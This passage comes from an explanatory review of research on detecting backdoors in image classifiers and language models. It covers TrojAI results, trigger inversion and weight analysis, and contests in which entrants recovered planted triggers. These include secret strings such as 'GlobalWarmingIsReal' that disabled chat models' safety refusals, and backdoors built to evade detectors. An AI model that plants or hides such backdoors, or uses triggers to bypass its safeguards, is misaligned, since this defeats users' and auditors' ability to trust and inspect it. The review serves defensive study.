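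The researchers compared the detector with three others. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a possible trigger for each class and flags the model if one is unusually small. Cassandra finds a noise pattern that makes a model misclassify many images, then classifies the pattern. Universal litmus patterns are test images optimised to produce different outputs from clean and backdoored models. The table shows each detector's AUC.

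| Detector | Digits | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost neurons, scored by integrated gradients | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Ghost neurons, scored by gradient × activation | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Cassandra | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Universal litmus patterns | 0.54 | 0.55 | – | – |

The paper describes consistent gains of about 10%, but the method clearly beat the best baseline only in Round 2. Elsewhere it was roughly level with Cassandra, which the researchers had to reimplement because its code wasn't public. Neural Cleanse may also have been at a disadvantage because it scored each model only 0 or 1, and finer-grained scores can produce a higher AUC.

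The average for Round 2 hides large differences. The results below are for a slightly weaker version of the detector.

| Round 2 models | AUC |
|---|---|
| Polygon triggers | 0.83 |
| Filter triggers | 0.65 |
| Trigger affects all classes | 0.95 |
| Trigger affects two classes | 0.63 |
| Trigger affects one class | 0.55 |
| Poisoning rate of at least 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Poisoning rate below 0.29 | 0.62 |

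The detector was barely better than guessing when the trigger affected only one class. A model with such a backdoor has to combine evidence of the trigger with evidence of the affected class, so the trigger alone may have little connection to the target. Filter triggers change the whole image, so they are probably spread over more neurons. An attacker could realistically choose either kind of backdoor, or a low poisoning rate.

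### How TrojAI tested detectors

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started TrojAI in 2020 to develop ways of checking models after training. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the programme's final results. A test team led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from networks with a few small layers to language models with up to nine billion parameters.

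In each round, research teams developed their detectors on a public set of labelled models. They submitted their software to NIST, which ran it on hidden models using machines with no internet access. Teams could submit about every 12 hours, so they could tune a detector to the hidden models by trial and error. NIST kept another set of models in reserve to check for this. Later rounds provided fewer labelled models, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored, because a real auditor would have few to learn from.

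A detector can wrongly flag a model as backdoored because of ordinary errors, such as often confusing two signs. The test team therefore tried to build models that were accurate and resistant to adversarial patterns, but false positives remained a major issue throughout the programme.

### Looking for traces in the weights

Weight analysis avoids the silent-feature problem because weights are visible whether or not a feature is active. A simple version from the University of California, San Diego, uses only the last layer. A trigger that works on any picture must make the model assign pictures from every other class to the target class. Reese and colleagues explain that this tends to give the target class an unusual accumulation of positive weights. The method adds up the weights for each class and tests whether one total is an outlier. Some classes have large totals even without a backdoor,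 so the auditor needs comparable models to set a sensible threshold.

Most weight-analysis methods train a classifier on many clean and backdoored models. Its inputs may be individual weights or summary statistics, such as the average and spread of each layer's weights. One method selects the 1,000 most informative weights and fits a logistic regression to them.

Individual weights are hard to compare across models because the order of neurons within a hidden layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons, along with their connections, moves their weights but leaves the model's outputs unchanged. Sorting the weights in each layer by size removes the effect of neuron order. Sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on separately trained digit classifiers, and from 0.44 to 0.90 on vision transformers that classified traffic signs. When models start from the same pretrained network, their neurons are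 already in matching order, and sorting discards useful information. In one such group of ResNets, it lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80.

Weight analysis is fast once someone has trained the classifier, but gives only a probability that a model has a backdoor. It doesn't reveal the trigger, so the auditor can't confirm the finding by setting off the backdoor. It also tends to work less well on larger models, where an attacker can spread the backdoor over many small changes. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, that no efficient inspection of the weights can reliably distinguish certain backdoored image classifiers from clean ones.

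### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that forces a suspected output. For a patch on a picture, the usual method optimises a mask, which sets the patch's position and shape, and a pattern, which sets its colours:

triggered picture = (1 − mask) × picture + mask × pattern

The search minimises

error in producing the target class + λ × size of the mask

averaged over clean pictures. Without the penalty on size, the search could simply paste a large picture of the target class over everything. A small patch that works on many pictures suggests a backdoor.

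Reconstructing an approximate trigger requires guessing the target class and sometimes the source class too. A classifier with 25 classes has 25 × 24 = 600 possible source-target pairs. K-Arm, a method from a Purdue University team, concentrates on the target classes whose candidate triggers are smallest or shrinking fastest. It sometimes picks other classes at random, in case the real trigger is slow to emerge. K-Arm cut scanning time by 62–99% compared with two well-known scanners.

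The search is harder in object detection because one picture contains many boxes that an attacker could target. Existing scanners took about 50 hours per model on average, but TrojAI allowed ten minutes. Purdue's ODSCAN narrows the search to the boxes that respond most strongly to a candidate trigger, and finishes in a few hundred seconds.

The table shows the AUCs that Reese and colleagues list under trigger inversion for the teams from Purdue, Indiana University and SRI.

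| Round | Purdue | Indiana | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Image classification, August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Image classification, December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Text sentiment, March 2021 | 0.94 | 0.95 | – |
| Text sentiment, April 2021 | 0.94 | 0.79 | – |
| Named entities in text, May 2021 | 0.92 | 0.83 | – |
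| Question answering, September 2021 | 0.92 | 0.84 | – |
| Text summary, January 2022 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | – | – |
| Image classification, September 2022 | – | – | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | – | – |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | – | – | 1.00 |
| Game-playing agents, August 2023 | – | – | 1.00 |
| Android apps, November 2023 | – | – | 0.99 |
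| Network traffic, February 2024 | – | – | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |

These figures give a favourable picture of the programme. They cover 17 of its 25 detection datasets, and Reese and colleagues introduce them as cases where the methods performed acceptably. The perfect scores on language models come from a test set of only 12 models.

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially for larger models, but its advantage varied by round. In September 2022, a linear classifier on the weights had an AUC of 0.99 on image classifiers, compared with 0.86 for SRI's entry in the table. On object detectors in February 2023, the best weight-analysis result they describe was 0.75, compared with 0.93 for ODSCAN. That round included a variety of datasets and architectures, which made the weights of different models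 harder to compare.

### Which results came from attribution

SRI scored 0.88 to 0.93 on the early image rounds. For image triggers, Reese and colleagues describe an SRI inversion method called TopoTrigger, which favours triggers that form a single connected patch and generates several different candidates, so that one is more likely to match the real trigger. Ghost neurons are not among the SRI methods they describe alongside these scores, so the scores are not evidence for ghost neurons.

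On Rounds 2 and 3 (August and December 2020), the best ghost-neuron AUCs were 0.76 and 0.72, while SRI's TrojAI entries scored 0.88 and 0.91. The comparison isn't exact, because Sikka and colleagues tested on part of the public set and TrojAI tested entries on hidden models, but the gap suggests that SRI's later methods were considerably better. Purdue scored 0.91 and 0.92 on the same rounds with trigger inversion, so the earlier weak results for Neural Cleanse understated what trigger inversion could do.

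Only one of the SRI methods in that account clearly uses attribution, and it is for game-playing agents that had to cross a grid while avoiding lava. The detector measures how small changes in an agent's observations would alter its scores for each action and its estimate of how good its situation is. In one example, with the trigger absent for both agents, the lava squares counted strongly against moving towards them in the clean agent, but this negative attribution was missing in the backdoored agent.

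A network trained on known clean and backdoored agents used these measurements to classify new ones. Its AUC was 0.99 in the July 2023 round and, without retuning, 0.98 in the August round, which used new environments. The scores of 1.00 in the table may come from other submissions. This is the closest TrojAI came to a class-conditional audit, with actions in place of classes. The detector worked without activating the trigger features because the backdoor had changed how the agents processed ordinary inputs.

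SRI's lowest score in the table, 0.71, was for classifiers of network traffic. More generally, Reese and colleagues found that a technique developed for one kind of AI often failed on another, and that teams had to do significant work to adapt their detectors.

### Sensitivity to training settings

A detector's accuracy also depends on how the model it inspects was trained. To find patterns across many rounds, NIST fitted decision trees that predicted whether detectors would classify a given model correctly. Reese and colleagues report that the number of training epochs, the batch size and the learning rate all had significant effects. The choice among well-known architectures often mattered little, but detectors did poorly on newer ones. They also did worse on models with few classes.

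In an October 2024 round on game-playing agents, the eight best detectors averaged an AUC of 0.95. Their accuracy was 94% on agents that succeeded less than 98.5% of the time in one of the environments, but 84% on agents that succeeded more often. In a February 2021 image round, models with two triggers were easier to detect than models with one, and the amount of adversarial training seemed to affect detection too.

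These are associations, and the settings often vary together. A longer training run also changes a model's accuracy, for instance, so it's hard to tell which of the two affects detection. But attackers don't need to know the cause, because they choose the training settings and could try several until common detectors fail to flag the model.

A detector's performance also depends on its own settings. NIST retrained two high-scoring object-detection entries with many settings, and both were particularly sensitive to the learning rate. A published AUC therefore measures a detector that its developers tuned for similar models, and an auditor who retrains it for a new kind of model may get worse results.

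### Natural trojans

Trigger inversion sometimes finds a strong trigger in a model that nobody has attacked. Reese and colleagues call these faults "natural trojans" or "natural vulnerabilities". Their example is a model that has learned an ordinary shortcut, associating cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker could exploit this shortcut much like a planted backdoor, so a detector that flags the model has found a real weakness, even though the result counts as a false positive.

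Ex-Ray, another Purdue method, tries to separate natural triggers from planted ones by comparing internal features. Suppose a scanner finds a pattern that turns "stop sign" into "speed limit":

1. **Find what separates the classes.** Look for the smallest set of neurons such that swapping their activations between clean pictures of the two signs also swaps the predicted labels.
2. **Find what the trigger changes.** Do the same for stop signs with and without the pattern.
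3. **Compare the two sets.** If they overlap substantially, treat the trigger as natural. If they don't, treat it as planted.

A natural trigger imitates the features that normally distinguish the classes, while a planted trigger should work through something else. Adding Ex-Ray to existing scanners improved accuracy by 17–41% for one scanner, 25% for Neural Cleanse and 2–15% for a third.

The rule is useful for detecting planted backdoors but poor at finding shortcuts. If a classifier uses feeders to tell hummingbirds from other birds, the feeder neurons would appear in both sets, and Ex-Ray would classify the feeder as a natural feature. Ex-Ray could also miss a planted trigger that works through the target class's own neurons, the kind of backdoor the ghost-neuron method depends on.

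Trigger strength offers another way to separate backdoored models from clean ones. TrojAI's evaluators optimised patches to fool both kinds of traffic-sign classifier from the September 2022 round. Large patches often worked on both, in part because they acted like a second sign. Small patches, the size of real triggers, also had mostly similar success rates on both, but only backdoored models had a group of very successful patches.

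Many of those patches were rediscoveries of the planted backdoor. Among small patches that started from a class with a planted trigger and had a success rate above 80%, 73% led to the same wrong label as that trigger. Excluding such rediscoveries, the evaluators found no small patch that worked more than 80% of the time, while planted triggers almost always worked. They concluded that natural vulnerabilities were a different kind of weakness and didn't appear to be distorting the programme's scores.

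Trigger strength may not distinguish backdoored models from clean ones in every round. The September 2022 classifiers had adversarial training, which weakens natural triggers. Round 2 had no adversarial training, and Ex-Ray reports that natural triggers were common there. Strength is also less informative in object detection. Adversarial patches on clean detectors can succeed more than 50% of the time, while reconstructions of real triggers often succeed only 50–70% of the time because the search doesn't recover the exact pattern.

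Some natural vulnerabilities involve no patch. The evaluators trained a classifier to identify facilities in satellite photographs and compared its error rates under different conditions. For military facilities, the error rate on pictures taken between 8 and 9 in the morning differed significantly from the rate at other times. The calculation treats time of day as independent of other conditions, such as location, which is doubtful for satellite pictures. The evaluators also searched many time windows for the largest difference, so the result is more useful as a lead than as proof that time of day causes the errors.

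### When the output could be any text

All these image methods can try each class in turn. A language model has no list of classes, and the auditor knows neither the trigger nor the attacker's target, which could be any text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ texts of just five tokens.

BAIT, which Purdue developed for TrojAI, doesn't need the trigger. It first searches for the target text, which the backdoor makes the model write. To plant the backdoor, the attacker trains the model to write this fixed text one token at a time whenever the trigger appears, so each token becomes a strong cue for the next. BAIT relies on this link between tokens, and Reese and colleagues report a proof that, under certain assumptions, it survives without the trigger. If someone adds the first target token to the end of each prompt in a large enough set of harmless prompts, the model will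 on average give the next target token a high probability.

The search uses this link to rebuild the text:

1. **Choose a starting token.** Try every token in the vocabulary in turn.
2. **Add it to harmless prompts.** Place the token at the start of the model's reply to each of a set of ordinary prompts.
3. **Extend the text.** Average the probabilities for the next token over all the prompts, add the most likely token, and repeat.
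4. **Check the probabilities.** If they stay high all the way through, the text is a suspected target.

Suppose the target is "Click this link for more information". After "Click", a clean model's next token should depend on whether the prompt was about cameras, websites or cooking, so no token has a high average probability. The backdoored model gives "this" a higher probability whatever the prompt, then does the same for "link", and so on. Averaging over unrelated prompts removes continuations that make sense for only one of them.

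With a limited number of prompts, the averages are imprecise and the correct token may not rank first. BAIT therefore follows several likely tokens at each step and drops candidates when the model's predictions become too uncertain. A 50,000-token vocabulary still gives 50,000 starting points, but that is far fewer than the number of possible texts.

The developers tested BAIT on 125 language models, about half of them with backdoors. They fine-tuned 110 of these themselves, 12 came from TrojAI, and the other three were OpenAI models that they fine-tuned through the company's public service. The OpenAI tests show that the method can also work without access to the weights. BAIT's average AUC was 0.98, compared with an average of 0.61 for five existing search methods adapted to look for a trigger and a target together.

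The main test used fixed target texts of 5 to 20 words, which suits the method, but many harmful behaviours have no fixed wording. For example, a model with a backdoor that makes it write insecure code may never produce the same text twice, so BAIT would have no single sequence to recover. Clean models can also contain strongly linked sequences, such as famous quotations, so a person should read any text the search returns before calling it a backdoor.

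SRI's detector, which scored perfectly on language models, uses a related idea. It looks for memorised sequences by measuring how much more likely the rest of a text is after its beginning than it is overall. Both teams' results on those 12 models are weak evidence of how their detectors would perform on harder cases. In a later TrojAI round, in October 2024, NIST used 136 hidden instruction-tuned language models, and all the submitted detectors had AUCs below 0.6.

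## Competitions in which the trigger must be found

Many TrojAI detectors give only a probability that a model has a backdoor. An auditor who gets a high one still has to find out what the backdoor does and what sets it off. People often call all of this "trojan detection", but it combines four tasks:

- deciding whether a model has a backdoor
- naming the target class, or whatever other output the attacker wanted
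- recovering the trigger
- removing the backdoor without damaging the model

Success at one task doesn't guarantee success at the others. For instance, an engineer can sometimes weaken a backdoor without knowing anything about it. Recovering the trigger can mean either finding any input that forces the output or finding the one the attacker planted.

Contest organisers plant the backdoors themselves, so they can score each task against known answers. The main contests took place at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and SaTML, a smaller one on security. The contests differed a lot in how much help entrants had.

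| Contest | Task | What entrants had |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2022, small image classifiers | Detect the backdoor, name the target, locate the trigger | Labelled networks with similar backdoors |
| SaTML 2024, one ImageNet classifier | Show the trigger to a person, name four secret triggers | The target classes, 12 of the 16 triggers, a public clean model |
| NeurIPS 2023, language models | Recover the planted triggers | Every target text, a fifth of the triggers, the original model |
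| SaTML 2024, chat models | Recover a trigger that works on any prompt | The target behaviour, a model that scores it, five models with different triggers |
| SaTML 2026, language models | Remove the backdoor | Several backdoored models, but no training data or clean model |

### The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge

*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) reports on a contest that scored the first three tasks separately. The organisers trained thousands of classifiers on four standard image datasets, including sets of handwritten digits and traffic signs. The triggers were random pixel patterns, either in a small patch or blended into the whole picture. Each trigger made the classifier assign any picture containing it to a single target class.

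| Task | Measure | Best entry | Best existing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the backdoor | AUC | 0.9998 | 0.737 |
| Name the target class | Accuracy | 98.6% | 55.7% |
| Locate the trigger | Overlap | 28.4% | 6.6% |

The overlap score is the area shared by the predicted and true patches, divided by the total area they cover. Two patches of equal size score 28% if each covers about 44% of the other. Entrants had to mark only the patch's position and shape, not its colours, but even this easier version of trigger recovery was much harder than the other two tasks.

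The winning detector was a regression model trained on simple statistics of each layer's weights. It had near-perfect accuracy without searching for a trigger.

In a fourth track, entrants built backdoors designed to escape detection. The score was the highest AUC that any of three existing detectors achieved, so lower was better. It was 0.94 for standard backdoors, 0.74 for a stealthier kind supplied by the organisers, and 0.49 to 0.54 for the three best entries. The scoring was flawed because it rewarded entrants for pushing two of the detectors below 0.5, and a detector below 0.5 becomes useful again when its output is reversed. The best entries still beat the organisers' stealthy backdoors after allowing for this.

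For the final round, the organisers used one of these methods to train new digit classifiers. Three existing detectors had AUCs of 0.49 to 0.60 on these classifiers, but two teams built detectors that scored 1.00. A backdoor that evades known detectors can therefore still be easy to find with a new one. However, at least one of the perfect entries was a classifier trained on network weights, an approach that needs labelled examples of the attack.

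### Twelve triggers in an ImageNet classifier

Casper and colleagues wanted to know whether interpretability tools help people identify a trigger, so they used everyday objects and textures as triggers instead of random pixel patterns, which have no meaning for a person to recognise. They planted 12 backdoors in one ResNet-50, which lowered its accuracy on clean pictures by 2.9 percentage points.

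| Type | Triggers | How the trigger appears | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | A small image pasted into the photograph | 92–98% |
| Style | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | The whole photograph redrawn in that texture | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | Fork, apple, sandwich, donut | The object happens to be in the photograph | 31–43% |

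Half of the patch and style triggers worked on any picture, and the rest worked on pictures of only one class. The green star, for example, made the network label wallets as orangutans. Each natural trigger worked on any picture, so the network could label a photograph of a fork as a "cicada".

The tools had a large advantage in the first test because they received pictures that already contained a trigger. Casper and colleagues ran 16 attribution methods on 100 pictures with patch triggers and measured how closely each heatmap matched the patch's true position. They repeated this on a second network, VGG-19. They compared the methods with a simple edge detector that ignores the classifier.

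Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records the change in the output, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods were modestly better than the edge detector on average, while the remaining ten, including integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, were not.

The measure may be somewhat harsh, because it compares each heatmap with a filled square, pixel by pixel. A map that marks only the outline of the smiley would score badly even if a person could use it to find the smiley. Occlusion produces solid blocks, which suits the measure. All 16 methods produced maps of the picture, so the test doesn't directly apply to rankings of internal features.

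### Reconstructing triggers from the model alone

In the main test, the tools had no pictures with triggers. They knew the target class and had to produce images showing what might cause it. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing methods and two new ones:

- TABOR is a form of trigger inversion.
- Feature visualisation creates an image that strongly activates a chosen unit. The researchers applied it to the target logit and to ten neurons in the layer before. They tried two ways of generating each image, one built from waves (Fourier) and one drawn by a small neural network (CPPN).
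- The adversarial-patch method optimises the pixels of a patch until it produces the target class on many pictures.
- Two methods do the same with an image generator, which makes the patches look more like real objects. One adjusts the generator's internal activations and the other, a new method, retrains the generator.
- SNAFUE, also new, searches about 265,000 real image patches for those that affect the classifier's activations in the same way as synthetic ones.

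For each method, 100 people saw ten images per trigger and picked the trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods. Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time. The table shows the average results for each type of trigger.

| Method | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Ten inner neurons, Fourier | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
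| Ten inner neurons, CPPN | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| Target logit, Fourier | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Target logit, CPPN | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Generator, adjusted | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Generator, retrained | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

The best single method scored 47% on average, and the small gain from combining all nine could be due to chance. Scores also varied widely between triggers. The retrained generator scored 100% on the sandwich and 1% on the fork, while the adjusted generator scored 98% on the fork. For each of the eight patch and natural triggers, at least one method scored 69% or more.

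If an auditor could pick the best method for each trigger, the average over all 12 would be 72%. But an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which method to trust. For example, 97% of people recognised the smiley from the best method's images, but only 70% did when they saw all nine sets.

Scores far below 12.5% show that the images led people towards a wrong answer. A misleading image may be more harmful in an audit than one nobody can interpret, because the auditor could confidently report the wrong trigger.

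Replacing the people with a model didn't work well either. When Casper and colleagues gave the same questions to CLIP, its average confidence in the right answer was at most 21% for any method.

### How a contribution ranking did

One of these methods is very close to a basic class-conditional audit. Casper and colleagues chose the ten inner neurons by doubling each neuron's activation on ordinary validation pictures and keeping those that raised the target logit most on average. At the last layer, this is the same as ranking neurons by their contribution to the logit, because doubling an activation adds that contribution a second time.

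The ranking therefore used the correct counterfactual class, but people identified only 24% of the triggers from the better version of the neuron images, compared with 37% when the same technique was applied to the logit itself. Casper and colleagues suggest that recognising a trigger usually involves several neurons, and that many of the chosen neurons had little to do with it. The ranking also used clean images, which may not activate neurons specific to the trigger.

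This result comes from only one network, and the auditors saw synthetic images instead of real examples. It is still the most direct evidence here that an ordinary contribution ranking is a weak way to find a backdoor.

### The SaTML 2024 contest

A public contest that ended in March 2024 used Casper and colleagues' classifier. One challenge was to beat the 49% with a new method, and the other was to name four additional natural triggers that the researchers had kept secret.

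The organisers' page, MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, lists four successful entries to the first challenge. Yun and colleagues won with a new record above 49%. The second-placed entry, FEUD by Moore and Shriver, averaged 45%, so only the winner beat the old score. Entrants knew all 12 triggers, so they could adjust a method until its images resembled the right answers.

Yun and colleagues improved the retrained generator. FEUD optimises a patch, uses CLIP to describe it, and then gives the patch and the description to a diffusion model, which redraws the patch. FEUD's percentages in Reese and colleagues' TrojAI report work out at 59% on patches, 63% on natural features and 12.5% (exactly chance) on styles.

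The descriptions help explain FEUD's errors. For the fork, the description mentioned a fork twice. For the jaguar style, it described a dog standing in grass with a toy. The backdoor's target class was "vizsla", a breed of dog, so the method had apparently recovered the class instead of the trigger.

The fourth-placed entry, Prototype Generation by Tagade and Rumbelow, was especially prone to this problem. It starts with an image and adjusts the pixels to raise the target logit, with few restrictions on what the result can look like. The network has learned many features that raise the "cicada" logit, including insect wings and bodies as well as forks, so the easiest way to raise it is to fill the image with parts of cicadas. The natural triggers were also fairly weak, so other features could easily crowd them out.

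Tagade and Rumbelow tried to fix this by replacing the plain logit with an objective based on cosine similarity and by rewarding varied images, in the hope that one would show the trigger. The ordinary features still tended to dominate.

The three higher-placed entries all explicitly suppressed the class's ordinary features. Yun and colleagues penalised patches that resembled the target class and looked for differences from a clean model's predictions. Moore and Shriver penalised similarity to five typical pictures of the class from Salient ImageNet. The third-placed entry, TextCAVs, subtracted a clean model's scores. Four entries are too few to show that this decided the ranking, but suppressing these features addresses the fault that Tagade and Rumbelow found in their own method.

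None of the methods worked well on style triggers. A texture spread over a whole photograph has no location to isolate, and most of these methods produce something that looks like an object. TABOR had the highest average, 27%, perhaps because the researchers let it alter the whole picture for these triggers.

### How TextCAVs works

*TextCAVs* (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024) was the most class-conditional entry, because it ranks named concepts by how strongly they push towards one class. It adapts TCAV, which needs example pictures of each concept, to work from the concept's name alone.

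The classifier can't read text, so the method uses CLIP, which represents text and pictures in the same space. Nicolson and colleagues run many pictures through both models and train two linear layers. One, *h*, converts CLIP's representation of a picture into the classifier's activations, and the other, *g*, converts them back. The training minimises two kinds of error:

- the difference between the converted and actual representations of each picture
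- the change after a round trip, when a representation goes through both layers and returns to where it started

The round trip also includes CLIP's representations of text. This helps *h* handle words even though no one knows what the classifier's activations for a word should be.

After training, the auditor can turn any word into a direction in the classifier's activations:

concept vector = h(CLIP's representation of the word)

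TextCAVs then computes sensitivity in the same way as TCAV. At the last layer, this needs only the class's weights and no pictures:

sensitivity = class weights · concept vector

This avoids the problem of silent features, because the score for "fork" doesn't depend on having a picture of one.

On its own, however, the ranking mostly describes the class. For a normal ResNet-50, the top concepts for "bullfrog" include "green frog" and "western toad". The contest entry therefore ranked concepts by the difference between two models:

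difference = sensitivity in the suspect model − sensitivity in a clean model

The numbers below are invented, for a backdoor that turns forks into "cicada".

| Concept | Suspect model | Clean model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insect | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| Tree bark | 1.4 | 1.5 | −0.1 |
| Fork | 1.2 | −0.3 | 1.5 |

"Fork" ranks last of the three in the suspect model but first by the difference between the two models. Subtraction also helps with the main weakness of ranking by gradient: rare but harmless cues can score highly. Both models should be sensitive to most of those cues, so their scores largely cancel.

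The method can find only concepts on the auditor's list. For the contest, Nicolson asked a language model for words related to each ImageNet class and removed near-duplicates. Such a list is likely to include an everyday object, but it can't include the random patterns of the 2022 challenge because they have no names.

### A shortcut in chest X-rays

Nicolson and colleagues also tested TextCAVs on a planted shortcut. They trained two classifiers on chest X-rays. For one, they removed from the training data every patient who had a collapsed lung but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker, so every remaining X-ray of a collapsed lung came from a patient with a device.

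They took 5,000 sentences from radiology reports, ranked them by sensitivity for "collapsed lung", and read the top 50.

| | Normal classifier | Biased classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences about support devices | 13 | 44 |
| Sentences related to a collapsed lung | 28 | 2 |
| AUC for collapsed lung, ordinary test set | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| AUC for collapsed lung, test set with the same bias | – | 0.81 |

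An auditor could probably have noticed this without a clean model, because nearly all of the top sentences were about devices rather than the disease. A test set with the same bias would have made the faulty classifier look better than the normal one.

The 13 device sentences for the normal classifier are harder to interpret because they may reflect either a real but weaker shortcut or errors in the conversion from CLIP. The sentences came from radiologists' reports, which often mention devices. Such reports might never mention a hospital tag in the corner of the image, so the same procedure could miss a classifier's reliance on one.

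### The four secret triggers

The second SaTML challenge was closer to a real audit, since entrants had no answers to choose from and couldn't tune their methods to known triggers. The secret triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant) were also weak, with success rates of 18–40%.

Yun and colleagues named all four triggers, as did Nicolson. Moore and Shriver named three, and so did Tagade and Rumbelow. An entrant who used SNAFUE named one. Some of the wrong guesses again resembled the target class. For "drum", one team guessed a basket and another a barrel, and for "punching bag", one guessed boxing gloves.

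The rules let entrants use any method, so the successes depended partly on the entrants' judgement. For example, Nicolson's method makes it easy to think of a new word and test it immediately. The result shows what a skilled person can do with these tools, whereas the survey measured what strangers could recognise from the images alone.

### What an auditor in the field would lack

Entrants in the SaTML contest knew the target classes. An auditor who didn't know them could repeat the TextCAVs ranking for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which takes little compute because the calculation uses only weights. But 5,000 concepts and 1,000 classes give five million differences, and some would be large by chance. The auditor would need to test the largest ones on real pictures, as with any other flagged feature.

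They also had a good clean reference model. The organisers had planted the backdoors by briefly retraining a public ResNet-50, so the two models were nearly the same apart from the backdoors. A company that receives a model from a contractor may have no similar reference. It could train its own clean model, but two separately trained networks differ in many harmless ways, and the subtraction would pick up those differences too.

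Information about the fault itself also helps. In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), auditors had to tell which of two similar models had a hidden harmful behaviour. With hints, auditors using methods based on adversarial attacks picked the right image classifier every time. Effective auditing of language models required some hints about the behaviour.

The European Space Agency ran a contest in 2025, described in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), in which entrants had to reconstruct triggers in 45 models that forecast several measurements over time. Entrants didn't know the triggers' shapes, how long the models took to respond, or how the attack worked.

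### Inputs that work and inputs that someone planted

The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge moved to language models. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in each of two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each trigger was a passage of text that made the model continue with one of 100 harmful strings, such as a computer command, and each string had ten triggers.

Entrants had the weights of both the altered and original models, all 100 target strings, and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the 800 triggers for the other 80 strings. One score measured how often their inputs produced the target string, and another, called recall, measured how similar the inputs were to the planted triggers.

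Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, report that their entries produced the target strings 97% and 98% of the time in the final results. Other leading teams did about as well. But no team's recall of the planted triggers was above 17%. Random inputs scored about 14–16% because they shared some words with the triggers by chance, so the teams had essentially recovered none of the triggers.

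A language model accepts a huge number of inputs, and many of them happen to produce the target string. Straznickas and colleagues tested how distinctive the planted triggers were by starting a search at each one and looking for small changes that made the string more likely. In the smaller of the final models, the search stayed at the planted trigger only about a third of the time. Otherwise, it found a better input nearby. A search for the input most likely to produce the string will therefore move away from most planted triggers, even if it starts at one.

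The team also noticed that a search for one target string went faster if it began at a known trigger for an unrelated string, sometimes needing only one to three steps. The backdoors may share some internal structure, which an audit of internal features could look for. But the organisers had trained the models to resist simple trigger searches, and this training also frustrated the team's attempts to work out what had changed inside the models.

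An input that forces a suspicious output is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor. In another part of the same contest, entrants used similar searches to make a safety-trained model misbehave, although it had no planted backdoor. As with natural trojans, the practical risk may be the same whether or not someone planted the behavior, but an auditor needs further evidence to show that someone tampered with the model.

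### Universal backdoors in chat models

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a SaTML contest with a different kind of backdoor. The organisers trained five chat models from Llama-2-7B to refuse harmful requests, but planted a backdoor in each so that a secret string switched the refusals off. Entrants had to find a short string that would work on any request. A separate model scored how safe the replies were.

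The planted strings lowered the total safety score from 12.0 to −37.7. The best of the 12 entries reached −33.4, or 91% of that drop, and the second-best reached −29.7, or 84%. Entrants came much closer to recovering the real triggers than in the 2023 contest. The second-placed entrant, Krystof Mitka, found one string, "ILoveAppleJuice", exactly and missed only the final exclamation mark of another.

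Both leading entries compared the five models. A language model stores a vector for each token, and training on a trigger changes the vectors of the trigger's tokens more than usual. The models started from the same point but were trained on different triggers, so an unusually large change in one model pointed to that model's trigger. For four of the models, the winning team narrowed 32,001 possible tokens to between 33 and 62.

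Hints and guesswork also helped. A month before the deadline, the organisers revealed that some triggers were readable English. For one model, Mitka's comparison clearly picked out only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real". He guessed that "Global" and "ing" were missing, which gave "GlobalWarmingIsReal".

For another model, the winning team found a string that worked better than the planted trigger and shared no tokens with it. So, as in the 2023 contest, a string that works can be completely different from the planted one.

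Rando and colleagues point out that an auditor is unlikely to have several related models with different triggers. The organisers also poisoned a quarter of the training data to make the backdoors strong, although 5% is enough for a successful attack. Weak backdoors may be harder to detect. Reese and colleagues tested four detectors that had perfect scores on strong backdoors in language models. On a small set of models with weaker backdoors, the worst result was roughly chance.

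The contest shows that comparing weights can work. None of the entries relied only on analysing the models' internal features and circuits, so the contest does not show whether a class-conditional audit could have found the same triggers.

### Weakening a backdoor without locating it

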